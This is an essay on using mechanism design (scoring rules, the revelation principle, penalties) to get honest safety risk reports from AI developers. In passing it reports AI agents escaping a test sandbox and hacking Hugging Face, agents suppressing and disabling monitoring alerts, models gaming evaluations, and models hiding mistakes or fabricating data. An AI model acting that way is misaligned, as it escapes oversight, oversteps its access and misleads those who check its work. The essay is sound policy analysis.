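# Getting honest safety assessments from AI developers when the stakes are not money

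## What developers know and what they stand to lose by saying it

Companies that build advanced AI systems know more about the dangers of those systems than anyone outside. Their staff run the tests and see the failures first, and their managers decide how to use a model before the public hears of it. Governments, auditors and company boards have to act on what these people tell them, but a company can lose a product launch, and an employee a job, by answering frankly. Economists call this gap in knowledge asymmetric information. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with it, looks for rules under which people with private information do best by telling the truth.

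Most of the classic solutions use payments to ensure that someone who tells the truth ends up with more money than someone who distorts it. In AI safety, permission to release a model, legal liability, reputation and keeping one's job often matter more than any payment a regulator could offer or demand. The difficulty is making honesty the best choice when those are the stakes. The reporter is the party that holds the information, whether a developer or one of its employees. The regulator is whoever receives the report and acts on it, which may be a public agency, an outside auditor or the company's own board.

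### What outsiders cannot see

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers could usefully disclose, much of which outsiders lack: current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety tests, harms and near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities such as deception, and occasions when a company's own safety procedures failed or went unused. Developers already publish some of this, but they largely choose which parts.

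The most concrete things developers know about are incidents. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) broke out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI was testing two models at the time, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, has since called the attack one of 80 known incidents.

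Staff doubts are harder to see because they may not appear in any test result. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills does not name these sources, and a reader cannot tell how many employees hold this view. The sources also described arguments over whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. A regulator who rules only on releases would never see such a model, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

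### Why a regulator wants a number as well as the data

A public body with legal powers can compel a company to hand over documents. In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation of its incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The regulator must still interpret the documents as a whole, and the people best placed to do that are the company's own employees.

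The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how differently people can read the same data. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, in one case to a third of their radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a "safety factor of three". The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, disagreed in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report. He argued that the seals were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a warning. An outsider with the complete erosion records could have defended either view. If the officials had stated a probability of failure, it would at least have shown which view they held, and how strongly.

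A regulator can also compare a probability with a threshold, and later with what happened. The probability alone is only a claim, so the regulator needs the data too.

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and privately believes it has probability p of causing a serious incident within a year of release. This probability is the developer's risk estimate. The regulator wants to approve release only if p is below 2%.

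The regulator can go wrong in three ways. First, the developer may not know the true risk. It may honestly report a probability of 1% because its tests led its staff to believe that, when better tests might have put it at 5%. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that this has become more likely, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Rewarding honesty does not fix this, because the developer is already reporting what it believes.

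A developer may also know about a problem and keep quiet. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. Developers may delay like this without intending to conceal anything. OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and Fischer and Presta report that it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Even so, the delay left the Australian government no better informed during that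 month than deliberate concealment would have.

Finally, the developer may believe the risk is 5% and report 1%. Incentives can address this failure most directly, but it is hard to prove. If an incident follows a report of 1%, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the developer lied, made an honest mistake, or gave an accurate estimate and was unlucky.

### What an honest answer costs

A fine is a convenient penalty because the regulator can choose its size and make it depend on how accurate the report was. Regulators have less control over the non-financial losses that AI developers and their staff risk.

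Most companies put release first. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it had held up the training of a new model for more than a month to improve security, and that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The filing had about 94 pages of risk factors, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the loss would be, but delay clearly hurts the developer. The regulator does not set the size of that loss, since three months' delay may be trivial for a developer with a long lead and ruinous for one whose rival is about to launch. More fundamentally, a regulator that can issue fines can punish a careless report and still make the right decision about the model. If refusal is the only penalty available, punishing a careless report on a safe model means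 keeping that model off the market.

Legal liability looks more like a fine, because much of it is money. But while a well-designed fine falls when the reporter tells the truth, a truthful report of danger can raise liability, because it gives evidence to whoever sues. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, asks a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). The facts he cites include OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had managed to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also accuses the company of deceptive safety promises and a lack of transparency. These allegations are untested, but another developer's lawyers could read the case as a reason to disclose either less or more.

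No official controls the penalty to a company's public reputation. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of its models hiding mistakes or making up data. Readers who see six cases from one company and none from another may conclude that the first is more dangerous, when it may only be more candid. OpenAI's spokesperson similarly complained that the California suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hold back for this reason unless they are sure that competitors will report too. But candour can also earn trust, so it is uncertain whether disclosure would hurt a company's reputation overall, whereas a fine is clearly a loss.

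An individual who speaks up mainly risks losing their job. Feynman (1987) thought that almost every member of the Challenger commission had a weakness of this sort. A general could get into trouble with the Air Force, and the astronaut Sally Ride still worked at NASA. Feynman considered himself free to speak because he had no such tie. The employer imposes the penalty for speaking, usually out of the regulator's sight. A regulator can also scale a fine to the size of the error, whereas a person mostly either keeps a job or loses it.

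### A company is not one reporter

So far we have assumed that the developer has a single belief, p. Real organisations contain many, and Feynman's appendix is the classic evidence. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The fleet flew 135 missions in all and lost two orbiters, or about one in 68 flights.

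He also collected estimates for the main engines alone. The last column of the table converts them into a yearly risk at nine flights a year, the number NASA flew in 1985.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per flight | Chance of at least one failure in nine flights |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 9% to 17% |
| Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for the engines | 1 in 300 | 3% |
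| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% |

A regulator with a 2% yearly limit would have grounded the shuttle if it had relied on NASA's own engineers, and approved it if it had relied on the managers they reported to. Engineers also disagreed with each other. The manufacturer's engineers put the risk about 33 times lower than the engineers at Marshall did. Feynman does not explain this difference, but it is at least a reason to ask who employs an expert as well as what the expert does.

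In a meeting at Marshall, a manager assured Feynman that engineers and management did not differ about the engines. Feynman then asked everyone to write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers put it at about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it and listed the studies and checks used to determine reliability. When Feynman pressed him for a figure, he arrived at 1 in 100,000. This was one meeting with four people, but they all knew the same engine, and the manager had trained as an engineer.

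Feynman's appendix leaves open two explanations for the managers' number. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the funds coming, or they may have sincerely believed the number because they hardly communicated with their engineers. In 1987 he offered a theory that combined the two, though he admitted that many people had told him it was wrong. He suggested that NASA had oversold the shuttle to Congress, and that the people at the top preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties because ignorance let them be more "honest" when they asked for approval. If he was right, a rule that rewards sincerity at the top of an organisation can produce numbers that are sincere but badly wrong. In the group responsible for the shuttle's flight software, however, Feynman found that engineers and managers communicated well and kept their standards.

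Regulators can reach different people inside a developer through different channels. Companies publish risk and incident reports on behalf of the whole organisation, and they also make filings to public bodies, some of them confidential. Outside assessors examine the evidence themselves, as METR, which evaluates AI models, did after the Hugging Face attack. In staff surveys, many employees answer the same question, often anonymously. Whistleblowers take a concern past their managers to an authority or the press. OpenAI has also begun to roll out an internal process for raising safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

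### The 2% rule as a mechanism

A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what the reporter may say and what follows from each answer. In the simplest mechanism for the example, the developer states a number and the regulator approves release if the number is below 2%. Suppose approval is worth $100 million to the developer, an amount called its approval prize and written γ. A developer that believes the number is 1% says so and collects $100 million. A developer that believes it is 5% gets nothing by saying so and $100 million by saying 1%, so it also reports 1%, and the regulator cannot tell the two apart. A mechanism is incentive-compatible when honest reporting is the reporter's best choice, so this one is not incentive-compatible.

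Adding a transfer, meaning a payment or fine that depends on the report and that the developer values independently of the decision, changes these incentives. Suppose any developer that reports less than 2% and releases its model must pay $5 billion if a serious incident follows within the year. The developer that believes the risk is 5% would now gain $100 million by claiming 1% but expect to pay $250 million in fines, so it does better to tell the truth and forgo release. The developer that believes 1% expects to pay $50 million and still gains $50 million overall. The break-even probability is the $100 million gain from release, γ, divided by the fine, which is exactly 2%. No developer gains by misreporting which side of 2% it is on, so the mechanism is incentive-compatible, but only weakly, because a developer that believes 1% loses nothing by reporting 0.5%. Eliciting the exact probability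 would require a payment that varies with every number reported.

This works only if the developer can pay $5 billion and the regulator knows γ. If approval is really worth $1 billion, the break-even probability rises to 20%, and a developer that believes the probability is 15% expects to gain $250 million by claiming it is 1%.

The regulator must also be able to commit in advance to how it will use a report. A developer that honestly answers 5% is supposed to lose only this one release, but once the regulator has the answer, it may want to open an investigation or hold up the developer's other models as well. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and began an investigation. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether the law required a report. The attack was public knowledge, so the office might have investigated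 anyway, but other developers will have noticed that the investigation followed the report. The regulator may also waive the $5 billion after an incident because collecting it would bankrupt the company. A developer that believes the answer is 5% but expects the regulator to break its commitment in either way has a reason to report 1%.

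## The revelation principle and quasi-linear utility, and where they stop applying

A regulator that finds its 2% rule unworkable might try a more elaborate procedure, such as a long questionnaire, a hearing or several rounds of negotiation. Nobody could examine every possible procedure, but the revelation principle makes that unnecessary. This is the theorem that, under certain assumptions, whatever a regulator can achieve with any procedure, it can also achieve by asking people directly for their private information under rules that make honesty their best choice.

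According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several economists independently extended it to cases where people are unsure what others know, and Roger Myerson developed the most general version in a series of papers, including ones from 1979 and 1982.

### Why asking directly loses nothing

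Suppose a regulator runs an elaborate licensing procedure, and every developer has worked out its best strategy. Developers that believe their model has a 5% risk submit file X, and those that believe 1% submit file Y. The regulator then replaces the procedure with a request for each developer's risk estimate. It promises to make the same decision for an answer of 5% as it used to make for file X, and the same decision for an answer of 1% as it used to make for file Y.

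A developer whose estimate is 5% could gain by reporting 1% only if it preferred the result of file Y to that of file X. But it could have submitted file Y under the old procedure, and it chose X, so it has no reason to lie now. The same argument works for any other pair of estimates, so honesty is every developer's best choice, and each gets the same decision as before.

In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) proves the revelation principle using a trustworthy mediator. The mediator asks each person for the truth in confidence, works out the lie they would have told in the original procedure, and acts on those lies. No one can gain by lying to the mediator, because that would only replace their original lie with a different one, and the original was already the best available.

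The honest procedure that the revelation principle constructs produces the same outcomes as the original, so any dangerous models that got through the original still get through. The principle is useful mainly for proving what no procedure can do. In one of Myerson's examples, a seller values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and only the person concerned knows it. If a mediator sets the price halfway between their stated values, a seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. Myerson finds a better plan in which neither person gains by lying, but one time in twelve a trade that would have benefited both fails to happen. The revelation principle lets him conclude that no other way of bargaining would give both of them more on average.

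The proof relies on four assumptions. The regulator must keep its promise to treat the answer "5%" exactly like file X, even if such a frank answer tempts it to respond more harshly. Every developer must be able to send any message without effort or expense. Each developer must also be able to put its private information, which economists call its type, into an answer. Where several people report, they must settle on honesty even if some other pattern of behaviour would be just as stable.

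### What money adds

Mechanism designers usually make a further assumption about preferences, called quasi-linear utility:

u = v(decision, type) + t

Here v is what the decision is worth to the reporter, given its type, and t is the payment the reporter receives, which is negative for a fine. Because t is added to v, a dollar is worth the same to the reporter whatever the regulator decides. The regulator can therefore choose the decision it wants and then look for payments that make honesty worthwhile.

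The best-known result of this approach is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Suppose three developers are considering a $90 million shared testing laboratory. Each states what the laboratory is worth to it. If the total exceeds the cost, they build it, and each pays the cost minus the total that the other two stated.

| Developer | Value of the laboratory | Total stated by the other two | Payment | Net gain |
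|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 million | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| Second | $30 million | $70 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Third | $20 million | $80 million | $10 million | $10 million |

A developer's own statement affects whether the laboratory is built, but not how much that developer pays if it is. If the second developer claims a value of only $15 million, the total falls to $85 million, the project fails, and the developer loses its $10 million gain. If the laboratory really were worth only $15 million to it, exaggerating could get the project built, but the developer would then pay $20 million for something worth less. Each developer therefore does best by being honest, whatever the others say. However, the payments add up to only $70 million, so someone else has to cover the remaining $20 million. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes this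 failure to balance the budget as the mechanism's main drawback.

The mechanism works because each developer reports how much it wants something. A risk estimate instead concerns the harm release may do to other people, and a developer may want release just as much when the risk is 5% as when it is 1%. If so, no payment that depends only on the report will separate the high-risk developer from the low-risk one, because both would choose whichever answer came with the better terms. The payment has to depend on what happens after release, as the $5 billion fine for an incident did in the earlier example.

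*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that when the regulator knows γ, the value of approval to the developer, every such honest payment scheme in effect charges the developer γ for approval and separately pays it for the accuracy of its forecast. The charge cancels the developer's interest in the decision, so it cares only about accuracy. The $5 billion fine, for example, is equivalent to charging an approved developer $100 million for its approval and paying it $100 million for its forecast, less $5 billion if an incident follows.

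### Why release, reputation and liability are poor substitutes

Most penalties available to an AI regulator are much smaller than this scheme needs. Suppose the regulator cannot impose fines but can refuse a developer's next model, also worth $100 million, if the current one causes an incident. A developer that believes the risk is 5% gains $100 million by lying and has a 5% chance of losing the same amount later, so it lies. To deter every developer that believes its risk is above 2%, the regulator would have to threaten to block 50 future releases worth $100 million each. Fines are limited too, because a company with only $1 billion to lose will lie whenever it believes the risk is below 10%.

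Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, model experts who have a stake in a decision and report probabilities to someone who pays them from a fixed budget. They prove that no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision unless the decision ignores the experts altogether. The worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the experts' stakes divided by the budget.

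Quasi-linear utility also requires a penalty to hurt a company equally whatever the regulator decides. This is roughly true of a modest fine but not of lost reputation, because a reputation for safety is worth more to a company with a model on sale than to one whose model the regulator has just refused. When the penalty is reputational, the decision changes how much it hurts, so the regulator cannot settle on the right decision first and adjust the penalty afterwards.

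The same penalty also hurts some developers far more than others. Suppose an incident leads to a six-month suspension of all the company's models, which would cost a large developer $5 billion and a start-up with one product $200 million. If approval is worth $100 million to each of them, the suspension deters the large developer from lying whenever the chance of an incident is above 2%, but deters the start-up only when that chance is above 50%.

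Finally, a fine transfers money, which the regulator can use to compensate victims or partly return to the industry as a flat rebate without changing anyone's incentives. When a company loses six months to a delayed release, or loses the public's trust, nobody receives what it lost, except perhaps its rivals. That makes these penalties wasteful, especially when they fall on a developer that was honest but unlucky. Legal damages are closer to a fine, at least for a company that can pay them, so liability departs less from the theory than a delayed release or a lost reputation does.

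### What a regulator can learn from talk alone

Now suppose there are no payments. Every developer wants approval, and its report is cheap talk, meaning the report has no direct effect on the developer's payoff and nobody can check it. Let q(r) be the probability that the regulator approves a developer that reports a risk of r. A developer whose true estimate is p expects a payoff of γ × q(p) if it is honest and γ × q(r) if it reports r instead.

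For honesty to be the best choice for a developer whose true estimate is p, q(p) must be at least as large as q(r). For a developer whose true estimate is r, q(r) must be at least as large as q(p), so the two are equal. Since p and r could be any two estimates, the regulator must approve every developer with the same probability, whatever it reports. This holds even if some developers want approval far more than others, because the comparison doesn't depend on how much a developer values approval.

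The revelation principle extends this result to every procedure that consists only of talk. If a regulator could sort developers through hearings or questionnaires with no checks and no consequences for lying, it could also do so by asking for an honest number, and we have just seen that it cannot. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) studies how to classify people such as loan and university applicants, and calls the problem "hopeless" under these conditions.

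The public can lose a lot when a regulator can't tell safer models from riskier ones. Suppose releasing a model brings the public $100 million in benefits and an incident costs it $5 billion, so the break-even risk is 2%. On average, a model with a 1% risk is then worth $50 million to the public, and a model with a 5% risk costs it $150 million. If 80% of models have a 1% risk and the rest 5%, a regulator that could tell them apart would approve only the safer ones and gain an average of $40 million per model submitted. A regulator that has only developers' unverified claims does best to approve everything, which gains $10 million per model. If only 70% of models have a 1% risk, it does best to refuse everything and gains nothing.

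Rewarding accurate forecasts does not restore full honesty by itself. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that if the regulator cannot also charge for approval, developers will all report their exact estimates only when every report has the same chance of approval. However, a regulator that tolerates distorted reports may still be able to sort developers correctly.

A developer may not want approval, because an incident would hurt it too. Suppose an incident would cost it $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Approval is then worth $100 million minus p × $1 billion, which is negative when p is above 10%. A developer that believes the risk is 15% would rather not release, so it can safely admit this. The regulator can now separate developers that believe the risk is above 10% from those that believe it is below, but all those below still want approval, and the argument applies to them as before.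 The regulator learns only what it would have learned by letting each developer decide for itself. Developers do sometimes hold back voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it paused training to improve security, but a regulator matters most when they would not.

This impossibility resembles a theorem about voting, but the cause is different. Gibbard (1973) proved the theorem in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it two years later. It applies when voters may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order. Without payments or lotteries, the only rule under which nobody ever gains by misstating their preferences is dictatorship, in which one person always gets their favourite outcome. Lotteries help only a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that any rule that uses lotteries, and under which nobody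 gains by misstating their preferences, is a random mixture of rules that only one person can influence and rules that limit the result to two outcomes.

A choice between approval and refusal has only two outcomes, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out honest voting on it. In a majority vote, for example, nobody gains by voting against the outcome they prefer. Unlike voting theorists, who have to allow for voters with any preferences, the regulator has to deal with developers who all want approval, whatever they know about their models' safety. If the regulator lets the developer choose the outcome, the developer has no reason to lie, but every model gets approved.

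### When a developer can exaggerate only so far

Real developers are limited in what they can claim, because a regulator can ask for test results and a developer with a dangerous model can improve those results only so much. Economists call this partial verification. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont pointed out in 1986 that the revelation principle can fail under partial verification, and Zhang and colleagues give a simple example with three types of reporter.

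Suppose a safety test is scored out of 100. Without coaching, developer A's model would score 60, B's would score 70 and C's would score 80. The regulator considers B and C safe and A unsafe. Each developer can add up to 10 points by coaching its model for the test, so A can imitate B and B can imitate C, but A cannot imitate C.

If the regulator approves every model that scores at least 70, A coaches its model up to 70 and passes. If the regulator raises the threshold to 80, C passes honestly, B coaches its model up to 80 and passes, and A reaches only 70 and fails. The regulator has sorted all three correctly, but only because B exaggerated. No truthful rule can do this, because it would have to approve B for honestly submitting a 70, and A can submit a 70 too.

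This works only if the regulator knows how far developers can exaggerate. If they could add 20 points, A would pass as well.

Andrew Kephart and Vincent Conitzer found the condition under which a regulator can insist on truthful reports without getting worse outcomes. As Zhang and colleagues state it for reporters who all want the same outcome, imitation must be transitive: if A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Coaching does not meet this condition when it can raise each developer's score by only 10 points. Hiding evidence does, because if A can look like B by withholding one bad result, and B can look like C by withholding another, A can look like C by withholding both. So a regulator worried only about hidden results can limit itself to rules that reward full disclosure. One worried about coached tests may do better to set a high threshold and expect some safe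 developers to exaggerate.

But finding the best bar may be hard. Zhang and colleagues prove that without the revelation principle the general problem is NP-hard, even when the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection. This means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

In the preliminary draft *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) reply that the principle still holds in the broader form Myerson gave it in 1982. In that version, people report their private information and take actions, and a mediator recommends an action to each person. The mechanism must make it best for them to report honestly and follow the recommendations. Perez-Richet and Skreta treat submitting a test score as one of these actions, which covers lies that are possible but burdensome as well as lies that are impossible.

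In the example, B tells the mediator that its true score is 70, and the mediator advises it to submit an 80. B does so and wins approval. If A pretended to be B, it would get the same advice but could not follow it, so it would gain nothing by lying. Everyone is honest with the mediator, and the regulator still sorts all three correctly.

This preserves the theorem, but not the simpler idea that a regulator loses nothing by just asking for the truth and acting on the answer. It is also awkward for a public regulator, which could hardly advise a company to inflate its safety results. Customers and other governments might also see the 80 and believe it.

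### When the answer is too long to give

A developer's private information may also be too complicated to report. Wüthrich and colleagues point out that an expert's full type can include the data it holds, its beliefs about what data others hold, its view of how the data bear on the outcome, and its stake in the decision. The revelation principle guarantees that a regulator loses nothing by asking for the full type, but the guarantee doesn't cover a regulator that asks only for a probability.

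Omitting the developer's stake is especially damaging. Under a fixed fine of $5 billion, a developer with a $1 billion approval prize expects to gain from release at any risk below 20%. The regulator could ask each developer what approval is worth to it and set the fine at 50 times the answer, but it would then need honest reports of both the risk and the prize. The developer with the $1 billion prize would claim that approval was worth only $100 million, which would reduce its fine from $50 billion to $5 billion.

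### When the regulator cannot bind itself

A regulator's limited ability to commit can undermine honesty even when its intentions are good. Suppose half of all models have a 1% risk and half have a 5% risk, with the same benefits and harms to the public as before. By law, a developer that admits to a 5% risk enters a repair programme. The programme is worth $60 million to that developer, while immediate approval is worth $100 million. A developer whose model has a 1% risk has nothing to repair and would get only $40 million from the programme.

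If the regulator could commit to approving a random 60% of the developers that claim 1%, a developer with a 5% model would expect $60 million from either answer and would have no reason to lie. But once every developer with a dangerous model has admitted it, the regulator knows the remaining models are safe and wants to approve them all. Without a binding commitment, developers expect it to do so, which makes claiming 1% worth the full $100 million, and those with 5% models lie.

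Partial honesty can last, however. If a third of the developers with 5% models claim 1%, a quarter of all the 1% claims are false. The regulator then expects neither a gain nor a loss from approving a model with a 1% claim, so it is willing to approve 60% of them. 60% of the safe models reach the market, as under the binding promise, but now 20% of the dangerous ones do too.

*Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) established the general result for a single reporter. A regulator that cannot fully bind itself can still ask the reporter for its type, and honesty can still be one of the reporter's best choices, but the reporter may not always choose it. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2022) treats what the regulator learns as part of the design. In our example, developers could report honestly to an intermediary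 that passed on a random third of the 5% reports as claims of 1%. The regulator would never learn enough to want to break its promise. The same 20% of dangerous models would still get through, so the intermediary would restore honest reporting without improving the regulator's decisions.

Commitment may matter less when developers have hard evidence. Perez-Richet and Skreta describe work by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2006) on a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request whether or not it is justified, much as a developer wants approval. When the speaker could present hard evidence, the listener gained nothing from being able to commit in advance.

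### When honesty is only one possible outcome

The proof of the revelation principle shows that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that nobody wants to depart from alone, but the same mechanism may have other equilibria. In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves that the principle holds in every setting only if the designer judges each mechanism by its most favourable equilibrium. A cautious regulator that judges mechanisms by their worst equilibrium may therefore do worse by asking developers directly than by using an indirect mechanism.

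In Whitmeyer's simplest example, two people each want to be honest if the other is honest and to lie if the other lies. They could be two engineers asked about the same fault, neither of whom wants to contradict the other. If the regulator simply asks them, they may both tell the truth or both lie. Whitmeyer then adds a third answer, with consequences that make it better than lying whatever the other person does. Neither will then lie, and once lying is ruled out, honesty is better than the third answer, so both tell the truth and neither uses the third answer. A direct question cannot achieve this, because the only answers it allows are the possible types. The problem hardly arises for a single developer, which has no one to coordinate with, but it could affect a survey of staff or reports from several rival companies.

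Money can also solve this problem in some settings. Whitmeyer shows that a designer who can make unlimited payments can adjust them so that honesty is the only equilibrium, while barely reducing the designer's expected payoff. The proof assumes that participants' types are independent and that each person's own type determines how much they value every outcome. Two engineers who know about the same fault do not have independent information, so a regulator could not rely on this result for them, even with unlimited money.

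## Scoring a risk forecast when the forecaster wants approval

The $5 billion fine gives a developer a reason to be honest about whether its risk is above or below 2%, but not about the exact number. To get exact probabilities, economists and statisticians use proper scoring rules, which grade a forecast against the outcome so that forecasters get the best expected grade by stating their true beliefs.

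### How a score rewards honesty

The obvious way to score a forecaster, by the probability she gave to what actually happened, can reward her for overstating her confidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a weather forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She expects to score 0.54 if she reports those probabilities honestly, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

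It is convenient to score the probability of the good outcome. Let p now be the developer's private probability that no serious incident follows within a year of release, so a risk of 2% means p = 0.98, and let r be the probability it reports. The two best-known proper scoring rules are:

| Rule | Score if no incident follows | Score if an incident follows |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, or quadratic | −(1 − r)² | −r² |
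| Logarithmic | ln r | ln(1 − r) |

Under the Brier score, the developer's expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The developer cannot change p(1 − p) by misreporting, and (r − p)² is zero only when r equals p, so the developer does best by reporting honestly. Under the logarithmic score, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the expected score is again highest when the developer reports p.

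Neyman also gives a geometric argument that covers every proper scoring rule. Each report fixes a score for each outcome, so its expected score is a straight line when plotted against the developer's belief p. Under a proper scoring rule, each of these lines touches a bowl-shaped curve from below at a single point. An honest developer's expected score is the height of the curve at p. If the developer reports r instead, its expected score is the height at p of the line that touches the curve at r, which is lower. The gap, written D(p, r), is the expected loss in score from reporting r while believing p. Under the Brier score it is (r − p)², and under the logarithmic score it is p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

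The logarithmic score penalizes understating a small risk much more than the Brier score does. A shuttle engineer who believed that the chance of failure was 1 in 100 but reported the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 would have lost, on average, 0.0001 points under the Brier score and 0.059 points under the logarithmic score, nearly 600 times as much.

### Adding the stake in the decision

These proofs assume that the developer cares only about its score. Suppose it also values approval at $100 million (γ), each Brier point is worth $5 billion to it (β, the accuracy weight), and the regulator approves any model with a stated risk of 2% or less. A developer that believes its risk is 5% can win approval by claiming 2%, at an average cost of $5 billion × 0.03², or $4.5 million. Any developer that believes its risk is between 2% and about 16% also has a reason to claim 2%.

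Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposed a remedy called a compensation rule. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor rents it. The mayor can pay the forecaster by an ordinary proper score and subtract whatever her decision is worth to him. If he exaggerates the chance of rain, he gains from the rental but loses the same amount from his pay, so his total gain depends only on his accuracy. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that keeps such an expert honest has this form.

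For a model release, the deduction is the $100 million charge for approval described earlier. The regulator could instead pay the developer $100 million for every refusal, which would also make the developer indifferent between approval and refusal. But a company could then earn money by submitting dangerous models. The charge avoids this problem, though it may make an expert unwilling to give a forecast. A regulator has more power than a mayor to obtain one, because it can block the release of any model whose developer refuses to report.

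The developer doesn't need to know the approval rule in advance. Boutilier points out that the regulator can announce the scoring formula and promise to deduct the value to the developer of whatever decision the regulator makes. Without that deduction, keeping the approval rule secret weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, because a developer can still guess roughly where the limit is.

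The regulator needs to know what approval is worth to the developer. Boutilier shows that if the regulator knows each relevant value to within some range δ, the developer can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The regulator can halve this bound by choosing the same point in every range, such as the midpoint.

Suppose the regulator knows only that approval is worth between $80 million and $120 million, and charges $100 million. A developer at the top of the range still gains $20 million from approval. If a Brier point is worth $5 billion, that gain can lead it to understate its risk by up to 6.3 percentage points, so a developer that believes the risk is 8% would still claim 2%. An 8% risk is well above the regulator's 2% limit, so it is little comfort that, according to Boutilier, the worst incentives to lie arise near the limit, where a wrong decision harms the regulator least. To keep the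 understatement within one percentage point, a Brier point would have to be worth $200 billion.

### What happens when the stake is unknown

A regulator that doesn't know the experts' stakes faces the lower limit on distortion that Wüthrich and colleagues proved. Informally, it is

distortion ≥ (γ/β) × sensitivity

Distortion is the gap between the decision the regulator makes and the one it would make if it knew everyone's true beliefs. In the model, γ is a limit on the experts' combined stakes, and β is the total budget for paying them. Sensitivity measures how sharply the intended decision responds to beliefs. The precise theorem divides the right-hand side by 16, and this simple form applies only when the stakes are small.

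They illustrate their payment scheme with a city that will spend $30 million on flood barriers, plus $1 million for each percentage point in the experts' average estimate of the chance of a flood. The city has $5 million to pay 20 experts. An expert who reports 90% receives about $125,000 if a flood comes and $50,000 if it doesn't. If every expert also earns $1,000 for each extra million the city spends, perhaps through a construction firm, the payment formula implies that each will overstate the risk by 6 percentage points. Side payments totaling $20,000 per extra million would then lead the city to overspend by $6 million. Doubling the payment budget would halve the error.

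The city can't correct for these side interests by subtracting 6 points from every report, because the experts' stakes are private and some may want less spending. Adding more experts reduces the distortion if their combined stake stays the same. With 40 experts sharing the same $20,000 per million, each would overstate the risk by 3 points. But if each new expert also earned $1,000 per million, all 40 would still overstate it by 6. Wüthrich and colleagues also warn that dividing a fixed budget among more people gives each less reason to work hard on a forecast.

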